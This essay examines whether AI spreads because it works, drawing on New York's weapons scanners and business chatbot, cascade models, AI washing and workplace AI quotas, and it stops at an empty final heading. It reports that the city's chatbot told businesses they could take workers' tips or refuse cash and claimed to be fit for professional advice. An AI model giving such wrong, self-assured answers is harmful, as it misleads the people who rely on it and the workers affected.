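# Whether AI is adopted because it works: the argument from hype and harm, and the dispute over progress

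## The two claims and what each would have to show

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies and governments have brought artificial intelligence (AI) into offices, schools, hospitals and public services. Some people hold that AI spreads because it works, since organisations buy tools that do a job well and stop buying those that don't. Others hold that organisations do much of this buying because having AI is valued, whether or not it does the job better. These critics add that the people who choose the technology often profit from it while others live with the results. If they are right, AI could become and remain common in places where it does the work badly.

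Most of the dispute concerns language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on. These programs learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text, including computer code, on request. An AI agent is usually built on a language model, but it can also browse the web, run programs and edit files over many steps with little human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, classifies both as "general-purpose AI", as opposed to software for one specific function. Sellers also use the label "AI" for narrower products, such as scanners that look for weapons, and evidence about a scanner has little bearing on language models.

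### Two projects in New York

The journalist David Roth made the critics' case in *Does It Matter That AI Doesn't Work?*, published in Defector in April 2024. He started from two projects of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City.

On March 28, 2024, New York Mayor Eric Adams announced a plan to test AI weapons scanners in the subway. He demonstrated a machine from Evolv Technology and said that hospitals, among others, had told him the scanners were "living up to our expectation". The city had already tried them for seven months in 2022 at Jacobi Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) reports the results, obtained through a public records request. About 194,000 people walked through the scanners, which sounded just over 50,000 alarms, about one for every four people. Around 43,800 of the alarms, a little more than 85 percent,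 were false. Law enforcement officers set off another 7,027, presumably with their service weapons, and other people carrying guns, knives or other weapons set off 295.

False alarms made up 85 percent of all alarms, and the scanners wrongly flagged roughly 23 in every hundred visitors. The 85 percent is less damning than it looks, because where weapons are this rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector. Suppose a scanner caught every weapon at Jacobi and flagged only one harmless visitor in a hundred. Leaving armed officers aside, it would still sound nearly 1,900 false alarms against 295 true ones, so about 86 percent of its alarms would be false. The stronger evidence against the Jacobi scanners is that they sounded one alarm for every four people. Roth adds that the scanners got worse, because the false share reached 95 percent in the last month. Hell Gate's numbers do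 not support this. The alarm rate hardly changed, but the share of alarms that came from armed officers fell from 14 percent over the whole trial to under 5 percent in that month, which raises the false share without any change in the machine.

The other project was a chatbot for small-business owners, which the city launched in October 2023 on Microsoft's AI service. The newsrooms The Markup and The City tested it the following March. The City (2024) reported that, according to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York law forbids the first two practices and, in all but rare cases, the third. The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened the warning on its page against using the responses as professional advice. A reporter then asked the chatbot whether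 it was suitable for professional business advice and received the answer yes.

Roth argues that these failures mattered to the public but hardly at all to the people in charge. AI was, in Roth's words, "far more successful as a brand or symbol" than as a useful thing, and a mayor or an executive who adopts it to look modern can succeed in that even if the product fails. Roth concludes that AI can replace human labour without being good enough to do the work, so long as the people who decide keep deciding that quality doesn't matter. Roth does not call this inevitable, and ends by noting that people can refuse what they are offered.

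But neither New York case shows a machine replacing a worker. Police officers had to stand beside the scanners. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv over its advertising, including a claim that the scanners cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. Roth's sentence about labour is a forecast based on how two purchases went, and it needs evidence from workplaces.

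The blogger Mike the Mad Biologist quoted Roth the same month and argued more bluntly that the spread of AI will depend on whether people in positions of power want it, and "not on utility, outcomes, or social consequences". Read literally, this is close to a truism, since every purchase follows the buyer's wishes. It becomes a substantive claim only if those wishes have little to do with how well the product performs, and the post's evidence doesn't show that. The post cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT-4 drew up treatment plans for 44 patients with bloodstream infections. Assessors judged one plan optimal and seven harmful, but these results concern the quality of the output in 2023, and would have given a hospital good reason not to buy. The post also cites a forecast by the writer David Karpf that AI agents, if they arrived at all, would be a luxury for the few. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*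 (2026) lists 30 agent products in wide use, so that forecast now looks wrong.

### The case for proof in use

The opposing claim to the critics', which can be called proof in use, is that people keep and improve technologies that work in practice and drop those that do not. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a very strong version of this claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that a sale happens only if buyer and seller both gain from it. When buyers stay away, the seller either learns and changes or leaves the market, which Andreessen calls market discipline, and over time "the best and most productive ideas win". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value, while the rest goes to society. Even if that is right on average, it does not show whether a particular chatbot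 was worth having.

Market discipline works only if buyers can judge the product, suffer when it is bad, and can go elsewhere. Andreessen partly concedes this. He warns in the manifesto that without such discipline "there is no limit to how crazy things can get", and that monopolies, cartels and centralised institutions do not have to care. A city government fits that description fairly well, since a shopkeeper who dislikes its chatbot has no competing city government to ask. Andreessen could therefore accept everything Roth reports from New York but deny that it is relevant to private firms. They would still disagree about how many buyers of AI are subject to the discipline Andreessen describes.

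A more modest version is that bad tools eventually get dropped and useful ones get better, though nobody can say how soon, and some people lose out along the way. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, Adams's chief adviser, made a similar argument when she defended the chatbot by comparing it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest. "Bad things were happening," she said, but now it was almost perfect.

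The two New York projects are a fair test of the modest version, because both have since ended. In the summer of 2024 the police scanned 2,749 passengers at 20 subway stations. They counted 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, and that October the city had still signed no contract. City Hall told amNewYork that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns, but counting alarms can't show whether they did. Still, the city tried the scanners and did not go on to buy them, which is roughly what someone who believes in proof in use would expect.

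The chatbot's end was different from MapQuest's. Officials improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, and by February 4 the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). So the city did drop a bad tool, but complaints from users had not been enough to make it do so. It acted 22 months after reporters had exposed the chatbot, and only once an election had brought in a mayor with a budget gap to close. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting and suggested the saving.

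Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). A poor public result in one city did not stop it from finding buyers elsewhere. The company may have improved its scanners since Jacobi, so the new sales don't prove that they still perform as they did there.

A critic of hype, meaning public claims that run ahead of the evidence, can still grant that AI has real uses. Molly White did so in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), after years of writing against cryptocurrency. White asked Anthropic's model Claude to proofread a newsletter, and it listed eight points. Four correctly identified mistakes, and a fifth identified an error inside a quotation. ChatGPT wrote a short program to convert a file, and it ran without changes. On a larger job, a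 browser extension, the coding assistant Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that did not work, and White switched it off. White compared the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern, and warned that critics who dismiss AI outright lose the readers who have found it helpful.

White found AI's benefits real but modest, and weighed them against the electricity it uses, the badly paid workers who label data, the flood of junk text online and the writers who lose commissions to a machine that does the job worse. This objection differs from Roth's, and better output alone would not answer it. The best evidence for proof in use comes from cases like White's proofreading, where a person tries a tool, sees what it does and decides whether to keep it. The technologist Anil Dash, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, agrees with nearly every common critique of AI but points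 out that its apps top the download charts because individuals choose them. Dash concedes that much of the wider adoption comes from companies bundling AI into products by default.

### Buyers, users and the people affected

White was both buyer and user. In large organisations these are usually different people, and in *Arvind Narayanan on Enterprise Software* (2019) the computer scientist argued that products then tend to be designed for the buyer. Narayanan compared them to baby clothes, which look irresistible on the rack but have eighteen buttons when made for gift-givers, and open in seconds when made for parents. Narayanan was criticising Blackboard, software that universities use to run courses. Administrators choose it, and because they cannot easily test how it feels to use, they compare lists of features. The seller therefore adds features, and students and professors get a product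 in which every task takes fifteen clicks. Universities did start to abandon Blackboard once enough users complained, which supports the modest version of proof in use. But Narayanan expected the next supplier's product to develop the same problem, because the committees would still choose by comparing features.

An AI system often affects people who neither buy nor use it. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US standards agency, separates those with the authority to acquire an AI system from its end users, and both from affected people, who may never touch the system. With the New York chatbot, City Hall was the buyer and a restaurant owner might be the user. The affected person was the waiter whose tips the owner kept on the chatbot's advice. The waiter could not cancel the contract and might never have learned why the money was missing. In the subway, the police operated the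 scanners, and the affected people were the passengers who were stopped.

These divisions weaken proof in use. Users and affected people learn plenty about whether a tool works, but someone has to pass that information on to the buyer. A buyer who suffers when the tool fails will look for this information, but other buyers may not learn it without press coverage or an election.

### Four steps in the critics' argument

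It is easy to take sides here by temperament. The Argument, a magazine, looked back over predictions about AI for 2025 and found that people who hated the technology had inferred that it would not matter economically, while people who liked progress had inferred that it would make everyone smoothly richer. A better way is to take the critics' argument apart. It rests on four statements:

1. People decide to adopt AI without evidence that it performs.
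2. Those people gain from adopting it, while others bear the losses.
3. The output is poor.
4. Use does not correct the mistake.

If all four hold, AI will spread and remain in places where it does the work badly. Rejecting any one of them leaves the critics with a weaker claim.

If decision-makers do look at evidence and act on it, adoption follows performance, and New York is an exception. A critic therefore has to show what the buyer knew at the time. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich said of the chatbot that the city was rolling out "unproven" software without oversight, according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The scanners are a less clear case. The city had evidence from its own hospital and still went ahead, but with a trial, which is a way of getting evidence. Adams weakened this defence when he said, as 404 Media reported, "Facts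 don't matter if people don't believe they are in a safe environment." By that standard, a scanner would succeed by reassuring passengers, whatever it found.

If the people who decide to adopt AI bear the losses themselves, they can still make mistakes, but they have a reason to stop. So the critic has to show what those people gained and who bore the losses. The gain may be money, as in the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that an AI salesman only has to convince the boss. Roth thinks that Mayor Adams's gain from the scanners was prestige. That is plausible, but Roth infers it from the mayor's enthusiasm, and an official who sincerely believed in the scanners would have sounded the same.

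If the output is good, Roth's essay loses its premise. People may still object to the harm AI does and to who bears it, as White's essay shows, but nobody could say that AI does not work. If use does correct the mistake, the critics have described a harmful trial period, which the modest version of proof in use allows for. The remaining dispute is then over how long that period lasts and who bears the harm.

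An AI can be excellent even if it was adopted carelessly or its use causes losses for other people. A company may buy a model only because its competitors have one, and get a good one by luck. An insurer may replace staff with a model that assesses claims more accurately, and keep the whole saving while the staff lose their wages. Whether that amounts to progress is a separate question from whether the model works. Similarly, proof that a mayor bought something on impulse does not prove that it was bad.

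Roth's claim about output has aged, but what Roth wrote about mayors and executives does not depend on which model they buy. Roth was describing the systems of early 2024, and mocked the industry for having built "a computer that can't do math". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems that pass professional examinations in law and medicine and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as experts do. Models still fail at some tasks that people find simple, as *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) documents. Anyone applying Roth's argument at the end of 2026 has to show again, task by task, that the output is poor.

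## How imitation spreads a tool before anyone knows whether it works

A company that cannot judge an AI tool for itself can still see which other companies have bought it, and even careful buyers can copy one another into a bad purchase. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how. In an informational cascade, each person copies earlier decisions and ignores their own information. Nobody in the model lies or cares about fashion, so people can behave sensibly and still adopt a tool without good evidence that it works.

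### A cascade, step by step

Suppose a tool is bad, but no firm knows this yet. The firms start out thinking it is equally likely to be good or bad, and buying it pays only if it is good. Each firm runs a private test that is right 60 percent of the time. The firms decide in turn, and each sees the earlier firms' decisions but not their test results. If a firm finds the evidence evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

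The first firm has only its own test to go on. The tool is bad, but there is a 40 percent chance that the test misleads the firm into adopting it. The second firm can work out the first firm's test result from whether the first firm adopted. If the second firm's own result is different, the two results cancel out and it follows its own. The first two decisions therefore reveal both firms' test results.

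Suppose the first two firms adopted the tool, and the third firm's test comes out unfavourable. That result cancels out one of the two favourable ones, and the remaining favourable result implies a 60 percent chance that the tool is good. The third firm therefore adopts it, as it would have done whatever its own test had found. The fourth firm knows this, so it learns nothing from the third firm's decision and faces the same calculation. Every later firm is in the same position, so a thousand firms may adopt the tool on the basis of two tests.

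If the first two firms disagree, their results cancel out and the third firm starts afresh. The outcome depends on which side first gains a lead of two. In each pair of firms, both wrongly adopt with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and both rightly reject with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Otherwise they split, which only postpones the outcome. The probability that the wrong cascade wins is

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

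The bad tool takes over the market almost a third of the time. On average, fewer than four firms rely on their own tests before the copying begins. If 101 firms had published their test results instead, the majority would have been correct about 98 percent of the time.

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, an undecided firm tosses a coin, which raises the chance of the wrong cascade to about 37 percent because later firms learn less from a coin toss. They also show that one respected firm can sway the whole market. Suppose everyone knows that the first firm's test is right 61 percent of the time. The second firm then has reason to defer at once, and all the later firms end up relying on a single test that is wrong 39 percent of the time. They would have done better if the first firm had been slightly less expert than they were, because the second firm would then have used its own test.

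The same process can lead firms to reject a good tool, and with the same numbers they would do so 31 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this happened with hybrid corn in Iowa, which farmers adopted, on average, nine years after they first heard of it. Imitation by itself is therefore no reason to expect firms to adopt too much AI rather than too little.

### How easily a cascade breaks

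Cascades are fragile because so little information supports them. In the worked example, one unfavourable public report, as reliable as a single firm's test, is enough to make the next firm consult its own test again, however many firms have already adopted. Even then, the cascade would form again 58 percent of the time. But repeated reports make a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 decision-makers whose private information is right 75 percent of the time end up in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public information. An average of one public report over the whole run raises that to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent.

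Experience can supply such information. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, where a new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. Someone who believes that people learn whether a tool works by using it could accept the whole cascade model and cite this village as evidence.

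The model also leaves out some ways firms learn from each other. In the example, a firm either buys or doesn't, but a real company can buy ten AI licences or ten thousand, and others can judge from the size of the order how well its trial went. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the correct one. But suppliers often replace their AI models, so a buyer may learn little about the current version from a public report on last year's.

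The calculation also depends on the firms making independent mistakes. If they all watch one supplier's polished demonstration, their tests will share the same errors, and pooling a hundred of them will not help much.

An AI cascade can last only if something keeps firms from learning how the tool performed elsewhere. Perhaps nobody measures the results, or the people who know them have reasons to misreport them.

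### Copying for the sake of reputation

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations often adopt widely approved practices to gain legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people whose support they need, rather than because the practices work best. A hospital or a bank may need a regulator's approval, and an ordinary company wants the respect of investors and the business press. The management scholar Eric Abrahamson applied similar ideas in 1991 to management techniques, which go in and out of fashion. In 1996 he added that managers also take up fashionable techniques because technical or economic change has left their organisation performing badly and they hope to learn something that will help.

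Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested what companies gain from following a fashion. They studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies and three ideas popular in the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and employee "empowerment". They counted how often the press mentioned each company together with these ideas, and adjusted the counts for the company's size or its total coverage. Since a company can get good press for something it hardly does, they also used interviews from another study, which had identified 36 of the 100 companies that had made serious efforts at total quality management.

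The companies that followed the fashion did not improve their financial results over three to five years, but they did gain in reputation. Staw and Epstein measured reputation with Fortune magazine's survey of executives, outside directors and financial analysts, and compared companies of similar size, performance and earlier reputation. Companies with a real quality programme gained about 0.35 points more than the others between 1991 and 1995, on a scale where the average company scored 6.7. Press coverage of the techniques improved a company's reputation even after they allowed for whether it had a real programme. Chief executives of companies linked to the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses.

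The critics' argument needs a decision-maker who can gain from adoption even when the organisation doesn't, and Staw and Epstein's findings are better evidence of one than an inference from a mayor's enthusiasm. But the rewards were limited. The companies were not rated higher for financial soundness or use of assets, where the people surveyed had figures to go by. Nor did the fashion raise chief executives' long-term pay, which companies usually tie to performance. Staw and Epstein also warn that company-wide returns are a crude measure, because a quality programme might have reduced defects or pleased customers without a visible effect on returns. Their data could not show whether executives had sought the rewards or simply received them.

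Fashions in information technology seem to work similarly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes research on 109 companies and eight innovations, including e-commerce and data warehouses. Companies that the press mentioned more often alongside an innovation growing in popularity scored higher in the next list of America's most admired companies. Several of these technologies are now ordinary parts of business, so the fact that a company gained its reputation from a fashionable technology doesn't mean the technology was bad.

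Bandwagons are most likely where gains are hard to quantify, according to *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*. The gains from a tool that drafts emails for thousands of employees are harder to quantify than those from a tool that reads meters.

### From ".com" to AI washing

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, companies could raise their share prices by changing their names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that announced new names associated with the internet, such as ones ending in ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, the shares rose about 74 percent more than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and they found no later fall in the period they followed.

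Rau has since attributed the result to investors in hot markets buying companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. That may be too simple. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, also found that prices rose after such name changes, but they rose more when the company made other strategic investments, so investors paid some attention to what companies were doing. Although many of these names meant little, the internet itself was useful.

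Today's equivalent of the name change is AI washing, the practice of exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, describes it as a way to gain legitimacy and compares it to greenwashing, in which companies overstate how much they do for the environment. Examples include relabelling software that follows fixed rules as "AI-powered", or advertising a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. Elsayed classifies these practices but gives no data on how common they are.

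The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* finds that executives mentioned AI in more than five times as many sentences on earnings calls with investors after ChatGPT was released. The increase could reflect more use of AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares talk with use for non-financial companies on China's stock exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025. Companies' scores for exaggerated AI claims were almost unrelated to their real investment in AI. Among companies that had trouble raising money, those that exaggerated more invested less. Their shares rose shortly after the disclosures and fell later. Long-term investors tended to sell, while short-term investors tended to buy in response to the claims. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, which also compares what companies say on earnings calls with what they do, finds that investors overvalue the exaggerators for about nine months.

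So the reward for talking about AI looks more temporary than the reward for a ".com" name, and by early 2026 it may have disappeared. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* cites figures from the data firm FactSet showing that, between the end of 2025 and March 10, 2026, share prices rose 1.5 percent for companies that had mentioned AI on their latest calls and 5.6 percent for the others. The difference may partly reflect which industries talk about AI most. According to the same page, Goldman Sachs found that only 10 percent of the companies that discussed AI quantified its effect in particular uses, and 1 percent quantified its effect on earnings.

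Regulators have punished some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle cases over false statements about their use of AI. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell their investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a note from the law firm WilmerHale, warns clients not to assume that fewer actions mean less risk. These rules concern what companies tell investors, but much exaggeration about AI takes place between a supplier and a customer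 or inside a single company.

A company that falsely claims to use AI can mislead others into adopting a bad tool, because they count its announcement as evidence. Suppose that in the worked example one firm in five, to gain prestige, announces that it has adopted the tool whatever its test found, and the other firms believe every announcement. The chance of the wrong cascade then rises from 31 to 54 percent. If the other firms know that some firms do this, they will give announcements less weight, and the effect will be smaller.

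### Executives who cannot admit failure alone

Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making*, a July 2026 essay by the data consultant Nikhil Suresh, gives one reason bad results might stay hidden. Suresh asked an executive at a Fortune 500 company why nobody there contradicted claims that AI had made people a hundred times more productive. The executive replied that customers' executives were making such claims themselves. If someone at the company called the gains implausible, a customer's executive would look foolish and might cancel a large contract. Suresh reasons that executives at the company's own suppliers have the same reason to keep quiet about its claims. Board members at large companies also told him that they were sceptical about AI but feared for their positions if they did not demand investment in it.

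Suresh calls this a coordination problem, because the executives would be safe if they could all admit the truth at once. The table below shows it as a game theorist would, with two executives whose AI projects have both failed and who can each admit the failure or claim success. The numbers are invented to fit Suresh's description. The first number in each cell is executive A's payoff and the second is executive B's.

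| | B admits failure | B claims success |
|---|---|---|
| A admits failure | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A claims success | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An executive who admits failure alone loses the job and gets 0. If both executives claim success, they keep their jobs but their companies go on wasting money, and each gets 1. If both admit failure, they keep their jobs and the waste stops, so each gets 3. Both are better off when both admit failure, but neither can gain by switching alone, whether both are claiming success or both are admitting failure. With these numbers, an executive does better by admitting failure only if the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

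A small change to the payoffs turns this into a prisoner's dilemma, which is much harder to solve. Suppose an executive who claims success while the other admits failure wins the other's contracts, and so gets 4 instead of 2. Claiming success is then the better choice whatever the other does, so honesty would not last even if both started being honest at the same moment. Suresh describes executives surrounded by people who want their jobs, which suggests that some of them face this dilemma rather than the coordination problem.

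For doubtful projects, Suresh recommends an anonymous poll in which the people involved rate the chance of success from 1 to 10. Typically, he writes, half of them answer about 3 and the rest about 8. In a coordination problem, learning that others share their doubts can give sceptics the confidence to speak. In a prisoner's dilemma, they still have a reason to stay silent after the poll, so someone with authority has to change what happens to people who speak.

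Either way, these executives differ from the firms in a cascade, which adopt the tool because they believe it is probably good. Suresh's sceptics may know that it has failed. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity enforced by punishment becomes harder to break as more people join in, while a cascade stays easy to break. One critical report could end a cascade without changing what a group of frightened executives does.

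Suresh's evidence for this is thin. Willison (2026) fairly describes the essay as full of anecdotes from anonymous sources. It draws on one consultant's work and about 300 conversations over the life of a blog that attacks AI hype. People who write to such a blog, or agree to talk to its author, are likely to share the author's doubts. Suresh's firm refuses to do AI implementation work, so it would not see projects whose owners got that help elsewhere.

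The essay also reports that every AI project the team observed over a year and a half was failing. It doesn't give the number of projects or define success. Suresh writes that the team had learned not to ask clients how their AI projects were going, which makes a success rate of zero hard to interpret. He often blames companies' poor management of software rather than the AI, and he allows that a few companies may be seeing clear gains. The essay is more useful as an account of why people might hide failures than as an estimate of how many projects fail.

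Doctorow (2026), in *The people who tell you ‘AI is changing everything’ are lying*, endorses the essay and makes its evidence sound stronger. Suresh described conversations over several years with people ranging from workers in niche industries to senior executives. Doctorow describes a year and a half of talks with "hundreds of executives" and their subordinates. Suresh wrote that the collapse of OpenAI would not affect his firm's current contracts, which Doctorow turns into a claim that it would not trouble any of the clients' businesses. Critics of AI can start cascades too, since a reader who comes across both pieces might count them as independent evidence when Doctorow's account relies on Suresh's.

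Doctorow also offers an explanation for why some people get so much from tools that fail in large corporate projects. Skilled workers who choose when to use AI can tell good output from bad, and they stop using it where it doesn't help. If that is right, a company's AI project can fail even though a programmer is enthusiastic about the same model, and we can't reliably predict one from the other.

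### When copying is the sensible choice

In the worked example, a firm that copies is doing the best it can with what it knows, because two earlier firms that agree are right 69 percent of the time and its own test is right only 60 percent of the time. Once a cascade has begun, the firm would waste money on a test, since the result could not change its decision. Staw and Epstein similarly argue that when people understand a technology poorly, copying others may be a cheap way to find something useful. But each firm that skips its test deprives later firms of a result that could have corrected them. This is an argument for public trials with published results, such as the one at Jacobi Medical Center, and for reading those results before buying.

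Companies may also worry more about adopting a good tool too late than about buying a bad one. Suppose a firm's only evidence is its own unfavourable test, which leaves a 40 percent chance that the tool is good. Adopting still makes sense if missing a good tool would cost more than 1.5 times as much as buying a bad one, because the expected losses are equal at that ratio (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1). A company could reasonably think it is in this position if its competitors might use AI to halve their prices, especially if its staff need a long time to learn the tool.

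But this reasoning needs an estimate of how much a company would lose by waiting. If the imagined loss is large enough, it can justify buying anything. Waiting also has benefits, since a later buyer gets an improved model and can learn from other people's mistakes. And an executive may lose more or less from waiting than the company does. Economists have also modelled managers who copy one another to protect their reputations, because a manager who fails alone looks incompetent but can look unlucky if everyone else fails in the same way.

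A company worried about adopting AI too late can buy a few licences for employees who want them and compare their results with the old way of working. It gains some experience with AI and loses little if the tool turns out to be bad. The same worry is a much weaker reason to make the whole staff use it.

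## What happens when employers order staff to use AI

Some employers require their staff to use the AI tools they buy. The consulting firm Accenture told senior staff they would have to show "regular adoption" of AI tools to win promotion, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Managers who issue such usage mandates usually want staff to find out where AI helps. But they can't easily tell whether a particular use helped, so they count something easier to measure, such as queries or tokens (the short pieces of text by which suppliers measure and bill AI use).

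In a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled it mathematically in 1991. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a weak reward for the measured ones or a flat wage. AI use is especially easy to inflate because an employee can type a pointless question in seconds.

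### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured how staff at a large Chinese medical-device company responded to a mandate to use AI. They had the text and time of every query employees typed into the company's internal AI assistant between March and December 2025. The company built the assistant on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and adapted it to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand.

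The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production on March 1, and by the end of the month only 14.8 percent had tried it. On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once would be warned, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The share who had used the assistant at least once rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June.

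Employees could easily comply by padding their query counts. In a 160-hour month, the fine was worth about three hours' pay, and an employee with 80 real questions could make up the other 120 in an hour, at 30 seconds each. Many employees seem to have padded their counts. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5 percent submitted more than 220. Early in the month, each workday accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, but each of the last few accounted for 7 or 8 percent. And 31 percent of all queries either repeated one the same employee had already submitted that month or had nothing to do with work.

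Gong and colleagues used a language model to classify queries as work-related or not, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The 31 percent may include a few people who repeated a question in the hope of a better answer. But it leaves out padding that looks like work, such as a sensible question about a product when the employee ignores the reply, so the true share of padding could be higher.

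A quota lets staff hide from executives that a tool is unhelpful, much as the executives in Suresh's essay hid failures from their customers. If the company had announced how many queries its staff submitted in May, competitors would also have learned very little about the assistant.

### What happened when the company halved the target

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found 200 queries a month difficult and time-consuming. In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at the content of their queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July and eight switched later. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

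Employees went on treating the target as a threshold, but they padded less:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10 percent | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Staff might have changed their habits anyway, so Gong and colleagues measured the change in employees' AI use after a branch switched and subtracted the change over the same months in branches that still had the target of 200. Suppose use fell by 35 queries per person in the branches that switched and by 6 in the others. The lower target would then account for a fall of 29. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company, such as a slow season. It assumes that both groups of branches would have followed the same trend without the switch. That is plausible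 here because their trends had been similar beforehand, and neither the make-up of a branch's staff nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch.

The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. Work-related queries fell by about three, a change too small to distinguish from zero, although the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 12. The queries most relevant to an employee's job increased by 11.5 a month.

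Gong and colleagues could observe individual performance only for the 500 or so sales staff, whose monthly sales rose by 7 percent. That is a surprisingly large gain from asking fewer questions, because at two minutes each, dropping 29 queries saves about an hour, well under 1 percent of a month's work, and dropping even 100 would save only about 2 percent. They suggest that staff may also have put the assistant to better use, or that rushing to fill the quota at the end of the month had been interfering with selling, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 13 percent, and the sales staff came from only eight branches, though it stayed about the same when any one branch was left out.

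These results concern the effect of halving an existing target at one company. Every branch received the original order on the same day, so the study has no comparison group without a mandate. The order very likely caused the share of staff who had tried the assistant to triple in a single month, but this does not show that they benefited from using it. Gong and colleagues did not observe whether staff used the answers. They also do not conclude that lower targets are always better, since a very low one might not get people past the initial effort of learning the tool.

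### A mandate on real work

An earlier experiment did compare people with and without a mandate. At a Chinese online education company, sales staff could let an algorithm choose the teacher for a prospective student's trial lesson. On average they did so for only 20 percent of prospects, and more often for those least likely to enrol. The company divided 171 staff into three groups. For three weeks, one group had to use the algorithm, another could not use it, and the third could choose. Cao and colleagues found in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* that being made to use the algorithm raised voluntary use over the following month by 15.8 percentage points.

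CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* reports that staff enrolled about as many students with the algorithm's choices as with their own, and with less work. Those whose enrolment rates had improved most during the three weeks used the algorithm most afterwards. This suggests they had learned what it could do and were not just using it out of habit, since a habit would have formed regardless of their results.

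Cao and colleagues' data are from 2019, and an algorithm that books teachers is much simpler than a language model. Still, this mandate avoided the main weakness of the 200-query quota, because staff had to use the algorithm on real customers and could not satisfy the order with pointless activity. After three weeks they were free to stop. The study is good evidence that people sometimes reject a useful tool because they haven't given it a fair trial, and that an employer can correct this by ordering them to use it.

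### Tokenmaxxing and its reversal

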